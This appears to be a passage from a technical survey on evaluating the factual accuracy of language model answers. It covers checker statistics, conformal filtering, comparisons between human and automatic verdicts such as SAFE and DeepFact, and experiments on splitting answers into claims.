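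Some systems only accept or reject whole drafts, then return one of the accepted drafts at random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the chance that such a system succeeds and shows that it has a ceiling. Suppose a quarter of the drafts are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. Of every 1,000 drafts, it accepts 225 correct ones and 150 incorrect ones, so an accepted draft is correct 60% of the time. Sampling more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is accepted, but the success rate can't go above 60%. With eight drafts it is already about 59%.

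### What a pass means when only some claims are checked

So far the checker has judged every claim. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) ask how much to trust a report when a reviewer checks only a few of its claims and finds no errors. In their model, a report has n claims, of which either none or m are false. The reviewer picks b claims at random, judges them perfectly, and passes the report if all of them are true.

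A report without errors always passes. A flawed one passes only if the reviewer happens to miss all m false claims. With m = 2, the chance of this is

q = (n − b)(n − b − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Checking five claims gives q = (5 × 4) / (10 × 9) = 0.22 for a report of 10 claims and q = (75 × 74) / (80 × 79) = 0.88 for a report of 80.

The reader doesn't know which kind of report passed, so what matters is the chance that a report is free of errors given that it passed. Bańka and Chudziak call this the predictive value of a pass. If c is the chance that the report was free of errors before any check, Bayes' rule gives

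predictive value of a pass = c / (c + (1 − c)q)

With even odds beforehand (c = 0.5), this simplifies to 1 / (1 + q). The predictive value is 0.82 for the 10-claim report and only 0.53 for the 80-claim report, barely better than the even odds before the check. The share of reports that pass also rises, from 61% at 10 claims to 94% at 80. Padding a report with true claims therefore makes it look safer to a reviewer with fixed time, while making the review less informative.

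The remedy is to check more claims as the report gets longer. If b of n claims are checked, the chance q of missing all m false ones is roughly (1 − b/n)^m, so for a given m, q stays constant if the share of claims checked does. With two false claims and even odds, a predictive value of 0.8 requires checking half the claims, 5 out of 10 or 40 out of 80. A predictive value of 0.9 requires checking about two thirds, 7 out of 10 or 53 out of 80.

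The rule is less harsh when errors are common. Bańka and Chudziak also simulated reports of different lengths in which a fifth of the claims were false, with five checks per report. The predictive value fell only from 0.82 at 10 claims to 0.76 at 80. Checking a sample of claims is a good way to detect a report with many errors, but a poor way to find one or two errors in an otherwise sound report. Reports with only one or two errors will become more typical as models improve.

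The predictive value of 0.82 for the 10-claim report depends on the strong assumption that every verdict is correct. With the imperfect checker from earlier (a = 0.9, f = 0.2), it falls to 0.74. Checking every claim doesn't solve the problem either, at least if a single failed claim means rejection. The same checker would pass a report of 30 true claims only 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). A strict rule therefore needs a second check of each claim that fails.

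### Deleting claims until the rest are reliable

A system can also delete every claim whose confidence score is below a threshold, chosen so that the remaining claims are all correct with a specified probability. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this method, known as conformal filtering, by adapting a general statistical technique called conformal prediction.

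The system sets the threshold using a calibration set, a sample of answers in which people have labelled each claim as correct or not. Each of these answers has a safe threshold, the lowest threshold at and above which every surviving claim is correct. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the system sorts the 99 safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 90th for all new answers.

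The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. If the new question is exchangeable with the 99 calibration questions, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the probabilities, its own unknown safe threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is then a 90% chance that this threshold is no higher than the one in use, in which case every claim left in the answer is correct. Rewording the questions can break exchangeability, as *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) shows for multiple-choice tests.

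The filter would meet the target even with random confidence scores, but it would have to delete far more text. Mohri and Hashimoto's best scoring method sampled five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim. On biographies written by GPT-4, filtering with these scores raised the share of error-free answers from about a quarter to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims.

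The guarantee holds only on average across prompts. Suppose four fifths of prompts are about common topics and the rest are about obscure ones. A filter that leaves 97.5% of answers on common topics free of errors, but only 60% of those on obscure topics, still reaches 90% overall. That figure would mislead someone who asks only about obscure topics. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this pattern in biographies, where the original method was less reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages had few readers. They set thresholds so that the guarantee holds within chosen groups of prompts, which meant deleting more claims about obscure people.

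Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, do not have to choose the groups in advance. They train a small model to predict the safe threshold from the wording of the question, divide each claim's score by that prediction, and then calibrate a single threshold on the rescaled scores. The guarantee holds on average even if the predictions are bad, but it does not apply to any single question. With Google's Gemma-3 12B model and a target of 80%, a single unadjusted threshold left 65% of answers about artworks and 88% of answers about films free of errors, compared with 81% and 80% for the adaptive method. Seven of the eight topics came closer to the target with the adaptive method.

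Filtering costs a lot of text:

| Study | Answers filtered | Target | Share of claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | Biographies by GPT-4 | 80% | About half |
| Cherian and colleagues | Medical answers by GPT-3.5 | 90% | 24%, or 39% with better scores |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues | Answers on eight topics by two small models | 80% | About 8–21%, depending on topic and model |
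| *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Short questions answered from retrieved documents | 95% | 4–31% |

The models and questions differ between rows, so the table doesn't show which method is best. But the loss is large in every row, and many of the removed claims are correct. Rubashevskii and colleagues' filter removed about four fifths of the correct claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested the method with retrieved documents and found that its effectiveness depends critically on the quality of the claim scores. A claim checker that finds good evidence could presumably supply better scores than a model's own confidence.

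An answer with no claims left counts as correct, since it contains no errors. In the experiments with retrieved documents, the filter met its 95% target in every setting, but only 10% to 51% of the answers still contained any claims. If nine answers in ten are empty, the filter can meet a 95% target even when half of the remaining answers contain errors. Cherian and colleagues suggest relaxing the target. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. An answer with a stated 63% target may be more useful than an empty one, though perhaps not to a patient.

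### Correlated errors and unequal claims

Many of the calculations above assume that verdict errors are independent, but in practice they are not. If a search returns a poor source, the checker may misjudge every claim that depends on it. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined automatic checks of mathematical answers, with eight answers to each question, and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question. At that correlation, eight answers provide as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

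The same figure may not hold for claims in a report, though even a much smaller one would matter. If the errors within each 30-claim draft had a correlation of only 0.1, the better draft in the first example would win about two times in three, down from four in five. But errors that two drafts share do little harm to the choice between them, because if the checker accepts the same false claim in both, their order doesn't change.

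Using several judge models has limited benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judge models. A majority vote makes accepted answers less reliable when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of difficult science questions.

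The formulas also count every claim equally. If a 30-claim report on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge gets only the cause of the collapse wrong, its true precision is 97%, the same as if it had misstated only the capital of Washington State. A reviewer who checks a random sample is equally likely to pick either claim. The formulas could weight claims by importance, but someone would have to decide how much each claim matters to the person who asked, because that can't be derived from the verdicts.

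## Comparisons of automatic verdicts with human labels

The calculations above start from the shares of true and false claims that a checker accepts. To measure these rates, researchers ask people to label a sample of claims and count how often the checker's verdicts match. The results can be no more reliable than the labels, and much of the recent work examines how reliable those are.

### SAFE and the "superhuman" dispute

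When Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind released SAFE in 2024, they compared its verdicts on about 16,000 claims with those of crowd workers, people hired online for small tasks. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the two matched on 72% of the claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It was also about 20 times cheaper than the crowd workers, and Wei and colleagues wrote that language model agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance".

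A smaller study had already found the same pattern. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-4 with crowd workers on whether each of 100 long answers contained any factual error. The two agreed 61% of the time. In 30 disagreements that the researchers examined closely, GPT-4 was right 77% of the time.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objected that "superhuman" here might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared the label to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that SAFE needed a comparison with expert fact-checkers.

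The human labels came from Min and colleagues, who had collected them for FACTSCORE. They paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour. Labelling a biography cost $4, and the biographies averaged about 34 claims. At those wages, $4 buys at most 16 minutes of work, or less than half a minute per claim. The freelancers also had to use English Wikipedia, while SAFE searched Google. These conditions can lead to errors like one that Min and colleagues found, in which a freelancer rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this on the newspaper's page but not on his. A Google search could well have found it, and SAFE would then have been right to disagree with the human label.

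So Marcus's objection seems fair, though the workers' haste and limited sources matter more than their pay. The price comparison has the same weakness. Labels at $4 per biography cost about 12 cents per claim, whereas Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid about $7.50 per claim to have three professional annotators check each one against web sources. Compared with labels like those, SAFE would look even cheaper, but it would be much harder to show that it is superhuman.

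Reviewing only disagreements also can't find any claims that SAFE and the workers both got wrong in the same way. If every claim they agreed on was labelled correctly, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the workers at most 79%. Any shared mistakes would lower both figures, but a review of disagreements can only raise a checker's score from the raw agreement rate.

### People also disagree with one another

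In later studies, annotators often disagreed with one another. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), people labeled 958 claims that models had made about scientific concepts. They agreed on 72% of the verdicts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was only 0.30. For claims about the arts and humanities it was 0.06, even though raw agreement was 73%. VERISCORE's kappa with the human labels was 0.27, about as high as the kappa between annotators. That figure may be too high, because the annotators mainly relied on the search snippets that VERISCORE had retrieved.

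*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* compared a small judge model with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. When the students disagree this often, their labels can't show whether the model is worse than they are, as good, or better.

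Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between checkers. If 80% of the human labels are right and the checkers' errors are unrelated to the labellers', a checker that is right 95% of the time will match 77% of the labels, and one that is right 85% of the time will match 71%. The gap between them falls from 10 points to 6, and even a perfect checker would match only 80% of the labels.

Two studies re-examined verdicts that had been counted as the checker's mistakes. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) examined 100 verdicts by GPT-4 with web search that contradicted the labels of PolitiFact, a professional fact-checking organisation. The researchers judged that 30 of the verdicts were wrong, 55 were not wrong and 15 were open to interpretation. In *NewsBench*, fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that a judge model had called false and experts had called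 true. The judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of cases. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

### DeepFact and audited labels

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately specialists label claims, using claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The researchers recruited doctoral students who had published in the field they would be judging, such as control theory or public health. Each student wrote six research questions, which AI systems answered by searching the web and writing long reports. The student then chose the three reports they were most confident about and labelled around 40 sentences from each.

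These sentences included 143 hidden test claims. Of these, 23 were true, narrow statements that the researchers had checked against the cited source. The other 120 were real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. For example, they changed a report's figure for the share of bacteria in typical farm soils that carry a certain kind of antibiotic resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In another sentence, they swapped the findings of two papers. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

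The students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every hidden claim would have scored 84%, but the students didn't know that most were false. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes can have been on true claims, so most of the mistakes were altered claims that they had accepted. The figure therefore mainly shows how often specialists miss subtle planted errors. Their accuracy could be quite different on an ordinary report with fewer errors.

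Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues then had the students revise their labels through a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts label all the claims, which gives the first version of the benchmark.
2. An automatic checker, the challenger, judges the same claims.
3. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its reasons and evidence.
4. An auditor compares these with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label if the challenger has the better case.
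5. The researchers score the challenger against the revised labels.

The students audited three challengers, each stronger than the last, without knowing how good any of them was. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The three audits took about a third of the experts' total time, because the audits covered only disputed claims.

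In the first audit, the challenger was right on about 73% of the hidden claims and the students on 61%, but the students reached 80% after seeing the challenger's arguments. They accepted the correction four times in five when they had been wrong and the challenger right, and kept their own verdict about five times in six when they had been right and the challenger wrong. On 11% of the hidden claims both had been wrong, and the audit corrected none of these. A dispute begins only when the challenger disagrees with the current label, so an error they share remains until a better challenger is used.

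### How well the automatic checkers did

The final labels form a benchmark called DeepFactBench, with 621 test sentences from 15 reports. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also built a checker, DeepFactEval. It uses the whole report to work out what a sentence means, runs several searches and summarises the pages it finds. It then returns to each page with detailed questions, and can search again if the evidence is insufficient. They report that it gave the right verdict on 83.4% of the test sentences, 14.3 percentage points more than the best earlier research agent and 24.9 more than the best traditional fact-checker.

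The table shows four of the checkers, all using GPT-4.1. The last column is estimated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFactEval | 83.4% | 88% | about 24% |
| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 99% | about 78% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% |
| VERISCORE | 52.5% | 37% | about 23% |

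About 60% of the test sentences are supported, so a program that accepted everything would be right more often than both SAFE and VERISCORE. The SAFE procedure is the same one that was called "superhuman" two years earlier, now running on a newer model. The comparison puts checkers that split sentences at a disadvantage, because a sentence counts as supported only if every claim in it passes, so one wrong rejection fails the whole sentence. These checkers also read only search snippets, which often lack the evidence needed to check a claim from a research paper. DeepFactEval's rates are close to those of the hypothetical checker in the theory section, which accepted 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones.

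The 83.4% can't be compared with the students' 90.9%, because the students' figure covers only the 143 hidden claims. The labels may also slightly favour DeepFactEval. Two of the three challengers that the students audited were versions of it, one of them running on GPT-4.1, so its own arguments influenced the labels. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the challenger's style of reasoning, and they plan to have experts review the labels again once more than 5% have changed.

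This accuracy cost $1.16 per sentence. Checking related sentences in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

### What this implies for fixed labels

If specialists miss this many errors in their own field, a benchmark that keeps their first answers fixed will count some of a checker's correct verdicts as errors. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for mistaken labels in three older sets of human labels. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence from paper abstracts, DeepFactEval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels, and in 12 of those cases the abstract didn't justify the label. One label accepted the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also reported a rare mutation that was more frequent among patients. On ExpertQA, where experts labelled answers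 to their own questions, specialists re-examined 30 disputed sentences without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFactEval on 28.

These reviews, like the one for SAFE, covered only disagreements, so they could not detect errors that the checker shares with the labels. The hidden claims are better evidence about shared errors, because a sentence deliberately made false has a known answer that doesn't depend on a labeller's skill. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make by themselves.

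When a benchmark's labels can change, a score of 83% means little without the benchmark version, and anyone comparing checkers over time has to rescore the old verdicts on the new labels. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also intend to use AI agents as the main auditors in future, with periodic checks by experts. Agents did well in that role in their experiments, but the labels would then depend even more on the kind of system they are supposed to test.

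### Easy questions make checkers look good

A checker's score also depends on the share of claims in the sample that are wrong. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used human annotators to measure this share for six leading models of the time, all with access to retrieved documents. For each set of questions, the annotators took 100 sentences per model, corrected the automatically extracted claims where necessary, and searched the web for evidence, spending about 12 minutes on each sentence.

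People found online support for around 90% of the claims on LongFact, an earlier set of questions generated by a model. The share was about 85% on the hard part of FactBench and about 60% on the 421 hardest questions in FACTORY. Some of the other 40% of claims on those FACTORY questions may be true, even though people found no support for them online.

Chen and colleagues chose the difficult questions partly by keeping those on which VERISCORE gave models low scores. This could have favored questions for which VERISCORE's search fails to find evidence, but people who did their own searches also could not find support for 40% of the claims, so much of the difficulty is real. Some of the older questions were defective, such as one in LongFact that asked about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494.

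The hypothetical checker described earlier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If 90% of the claims are true, as was roughly the case on LongFact, its verdicts are right 89% of the time, slightly less often than if it accepted everything. Fewer than half of the claims it rejects are really false. If only 60% of the claims are true, its verdicts are right 86% of the time, compared with 60% for accepting everything, and 84% of its rejections are correct. The checker is therefore more useful in the second case, despite its lower accuracy. The same arithmetic probably partly explains why VERISCORE's acceptances were much more reliable than its rejections (97% right against 65%) in a small audit by Amatya and colleagues.

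### Which claims end up in the sample

All these studies measure how often verdicts are right on sampled claims. They can't show whether those claims were important, because most count a wrong verdict on a passing detail the same as one on the main point.

Niwa and colleagues also had annotators label each claim's importance. They collected 1,913 claims from models' answers to 85 questions based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, a claim that it normally costs money is a main claim because it answers the question, while a claim about hospital fees is supplementary. Only 25% of the claims were main claims. All six models tested as checkers were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three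 of them. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but was less accurate on main claims than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (67.0% versus 70.7%).

The DeepFact researchers rated how central each sentence was to its report and took most of their sample from the top two levels. They also oversampled sentences that an automatic checker had doubted. This puts the experts' time where it is most useful, but the resulting accuracy is for a deliberately difficult selection of sentences, not the whole report.

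A test that uses only the claims a checker extracted cannot show which claims it missed. *GANDR* (2026), a system for checking legal answers, found 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and the annotators agreed with 80% of its flags. But they labelled only claims the software had extracted, so its true detection rate across all the claims in an answer could be lower.

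## Experiments on how answers are split into claims

The accuracy figures above describe whole checkers, so they don't measure how many wrong verdicts began with a bad split. Researchers test this by keeping the judge model the same and changing how a program splits the text. Claim size is hard to choose because a small claim is easy to judge but loses the context that gives it a definite meaning. Putting the context back makes the claim longer, and it then contains several facts again.

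Suppose an answer about the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge contains this invented sentence: "Because solid girders ran along the sides of its deck, the bridge twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles per hour." A program could treat it in three ways.

| Split | Claims | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | If the verdict is "not supported", nobody knows which detail failed |
| Small claims | Solid girders ran along the sides of its deck. The bridge twisted apart. The wind blew at about 40 miles per hour. | A search can't tell which bridge or which day, and "because" has gone |
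| Small claims with context | Solid girders ran along the sides of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge's deck. The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart on 7 November 1940. The wind blew at about 40 miles per hour when the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart on 7 November 1940. | The last claim contains a speed, an event and a date, so a wrong date would fail a correct speed. "Because" is still missing |

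Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025) studied this conflict between splitting and decontextualisation in *DnDScore*. They found that factuality scores depend on which splitting, rewriting and judging methods a checker combines. Their own method gives the judge the small claim together with its context, which the judge uses to identify what the claim is about but doesn't have to verify. In the bridge example, the judge would use the date to find the right storm but check only the wind speed. The method still wouldn't check the causal link that was lost in splitting.

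A splitter can also add claims that the original text doesn't support. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that the original text supported only 86% of the claims one splitting method produced. It recommends deleting the unsupported claims before any search, since otherwise the checker counts them against the answer.

### Weak judges, strong judges and long texts

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared splitting with no splitting, using GPT-4o-mini as the splitter and three judges. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were AlignScore, MiniCheck-7B (a small model trained for fact-checking) and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing scores 50%.

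| Texts | Judge | No splitting | VERISCORE prompt | FACTSCORE prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak judges and hurt strong ones. The table only roughly supports this, because GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the VERISCORE prompt than with no splitting. It did much worse with the FACTSCORE prompt, which produced 8.7 claims per answer, compared with 5.1 for VERISCORE. The number of claims seems to matter as well as the strength of the judge.

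Their explanation is a trade-off. Let A(whole) be the judge's accuracy on the unsplit text and A(part) its accuracy on the simpler pieces. One search on the whole text goes wrong with probability e, while splitting and then searching for every piece goes wrong with a larger probability E. Splitting pays if

A(part) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Suppose that E is 0.15 and e is 0.05. If a weak judge has an accuracy of 0.60 on whole texts and 0.80 on pieces, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 0.57 to 0.68. For a strong judge with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.90, splitting lowers it from 0.81 to 0.77. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e.

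They did test the formula's prediction that splitting should help more with longer texts. They combined single-sentence claims from Bing Chat answers into texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. The table shows F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the resulting verdicts.

| Pieces | 1 sentence | 3 sentences | 6 sentences | 9 sentences |
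|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no splitting) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only made results worse. Splitting longer texts into a few pieces improved results, but the improvement disappeared as the number of pieces grew. The best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from splitting a text into its sentences.

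*CREDENCE* (2026), which uses a version of Qwen3-8B trained as a judge, gives one reason why a judge fails on a compound claim. Strong evidence for two of the claim's three assertions can outweigh evidence that contradicts the third.

Bad splits explain part of the harm. Hu and colleagues examined cases in which the judge was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. They found pieces that left out context, made vague references, repeated information needlessly or changed the meaning. The FACTSCORE prompt mostly produced too many pieces, while the VERISCORE prompt tended to leave things out. When they had a model find such faults and redo the split, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with the FACTSCORE prompt, slightly better than with no splitting.

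Splitting claims helped little in tests with stronger judges. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change for GPT-4 when a program split claims into their two to four facts, although the cost rose two- to fourfold. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers into yes/no questions lowered accuracy, because some questions distracted the model from the relevant fact. Sampling several reasoning attempts already covered the different aspects of a claim, so splitting added nothing.

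### Fitting the claim size to the judge

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, asked whether each judge has its own best claim size. They measured size as atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so a claim with four facts has atomicity 2. They took single facts that people had extracted from the FACTSCORE biographies and merged them in pairs to make larger claims. They measured each judge's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". With retrieved passages as evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with one fact, an older 7B Llama model about claims with two, and a 3B T5 model trained on the FACTSCORE data about claims with four.

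Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split a claim further. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its choices. Whenever the network chose to split, Llama 3 70B cut the claim in two, and the reward was the change in the judge's confidence. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, this method raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 on claims of two or four facts from PerplexityAI's biographies.

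On ChatGPT's biographies, confidence rose but accuracy did not. For claims of four facts with retrieved evidence, the trained network reached an accuracy of 0.65, while four existing prompts reached between 0.81 and 0.89. The judge's tendency to accept or reject claims may explain the difference. Several prompts scored exactly 0.835 on the four-fact ChatGPT claims and exactly 0.392 on the PerplexityAI ones, as would be expected if the judge rejected every claim. If the trained splits made the judge accept more claims, accuracy would rise where most claims are true and fall where most are false. Magomere and colleagues later tested the same method on Bing Chat answers, where it recognised 94% of supported answers but only 8% of unsupported ones.

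Magomere and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to split text into claims. They first trained it on about 13,700 splits written by a much larger model, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for correct formatting, for splits that led MiniCheck-7B to the right verdict, and for claims that passed a quality checklist. The trained splitter did about as well as a prompted model with 405 billion parameters. Across six sets of texts, MiniCheck-7B reached an average macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the two labels) of 71.8% with the trained splitter, 71.1% with the 405B model and 69.2% with the 8B model before training.

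Without the checklist and without the initial examples, the splitter learned to produce fewer and coarser claims. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers on subjects outside the splitter's training, macro-F1 fell from 68.6% before training to 64.9% or lower. The full method reached 67.2%, still below the score before training. With ClearCheck-8B as the judge instead of MiniCheck-7B, the trained splitter still beat the prompted one on five of the six sets, but it did worse on the long Bing Chat answers. A splitter fitted to one judge therefore needs retesting when the judge changes.

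### Each part needs its own evidence

In most of these experiments, changing how an answer is split also changes the search results, because each claim becomes a search query. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* by fixing the evidence in advance. They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during five news events and paired them with news articles published within two days of each event. GPT-3.5 split the rumours into 1,169 parts using the FACTSCORE method, and people checked the results. Three doctoral students then labelled each part true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label.

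The judge, Qwen3-14B, labelled each whole rumour true or false. Given the unsplit rumour and all its evidence, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.564. The table shows its scores when it also received the parts, either with the full evidence repeated after every part or with only the sentences that the students had marked for each part.

| Labels supplied for the parts | Full evidence repeated | Own evidence for each part |
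|---|---|---|
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |
| Written by people | 0.587 | 0.627 |

Splitting answers clearly helped only with both matched evidence and correct labels. When the full evidence was repeated, the improvement from correct labels was not statistically significant, and predicted labels made results much worse. Matched evidence without labels was slightly worse than not splitting, so narrowing the evidence isn't enough if the judge has to assess every part itself.

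On two other collections, Akhter and colleagues also tested repeated evidence without labels, a setup they consider close to real-world use. On claims about COVID-19, splitting hardly changed the macro-F1 (0.737 without it, 0.725 with it). On a collection covering many subjects, with several sources per claim, the macro-F1 fell from 0.755 without splitting to 0.688 with it.

The kind of labelling error also seems to matter. A small graph-based model was worse than Qwen3-14B at labelling parts overall, and it labelled 35% of them "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. Yet with matched evidence, its labels led to a macro-F1 of 0.584 for whole rumours, close to the 0.596 obtained with Qwen's labels. Akhter and colleagues infer that an undecided label does less harm than a wrong one. That is plausible, but the graph-based model's results varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence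 for it.

Qwen3-14B reached only 0.627 even with a correct label on every part. Either it used the labels poorly, or the truth of a rumour often doesn't follow from its parts as the students labelled them. A stronger judge might do much better with the same material. Checkers such as SAFE and VERISCORE search separately for each claim, which brings them closer to matched evidence. But the students picked out the relevant sentences by hand, and a search engine won't always find such sentences.

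### Conditions and causes that drop out

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined what is lost when answers are split into claims. Four annotators read 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and judged 12.7% of them incomplete. In about half of these, SAFE had dropped a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if nobody wanted gold jewellery, and SAFE extracted the fall in price without that condition. SAFE extracted about 24 claims per answer and missed an average of 1.2 statements about cause, condition or time order.

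The checker VERIFACT adds a repair step to SAFE. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B each look for incomplete claims and missing relationships. If at least one of them flags a problem, models rewrite the incomplete claim or add a new claim for the missing relationship. On answers chosen because SAFE had trouble with them, the share of incomplete claims fell from 56.7% to 22.5%. Coverage of the claims that people had written by hand rose from 77.5% to 87.1%.

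When people completed the faulty claims, 24.9% of them received a different label, which usually meant fewer supported claims and more contradicted ones. A checker that ignores incomplete claims will therefore tend to overstate an answer's factual precision. The overall effect may be modest, since if 12.7% of claims are incomplete and a quarter of those change label, about 3% of all verdicts change. A lost "if" or "because" can still matter more than that, because it often carries the main point of an explanation.

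Liu and colleagues also address how to choose K, the number of supported claims that F1@K expects in a full answer. Their benchmark, FACTRBENCH, has 1,096 questions, each with a list of reference facts, so recall is the share of those facts that an answer covers. For 649 questions, the facts come from answers by four leading models of the time, filtered by VERIFACT. For the other 447, they come from highly rated answers on Reddit. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B correctly said that the country had no official language but gave no reasons. It scored 100% for precision and 34% for recall.

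The reference lists are also biased, so GPT-4o's recall is not a good estimate of how complete its answers are. Its recall of 77% on the first group of questions is inflated because it had helped to write the list. Its recall of 17% on the Reddit questions comes from comparing one answer with everything that several people chose to mention.

### Keeping sentences whole until there is a reason to split them

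*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences by default. A model lists the pairs of things that a sentence connects with a checkable fact, such as a bridge and its girders, and these pairs form a graph. If the graph is connected and no two things are more than three links apart, the judge gives a single verdict on the sentence. Otherwise it judges each pair separately, using the full sentence as context. If it finds no contradiction but can't decide on some pairs, the system writes a new claim from that part of the sentence and searches again.

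Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VERISCORE on 2,468 sentences that both methods had judged, using GPT-4o-mini for each. Balanced accuracy on "supported" versus "not supported" was practically the same, at 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VERISCORE. With three labels (supported, refuted and not enough evidence), ElementCheck was ahead by 57.1% to 51.8%. It also made about 26 model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VERISCORE. Across five judge models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck had the best average score when accuracy was multiplied by the share of sentences that received a verdict.

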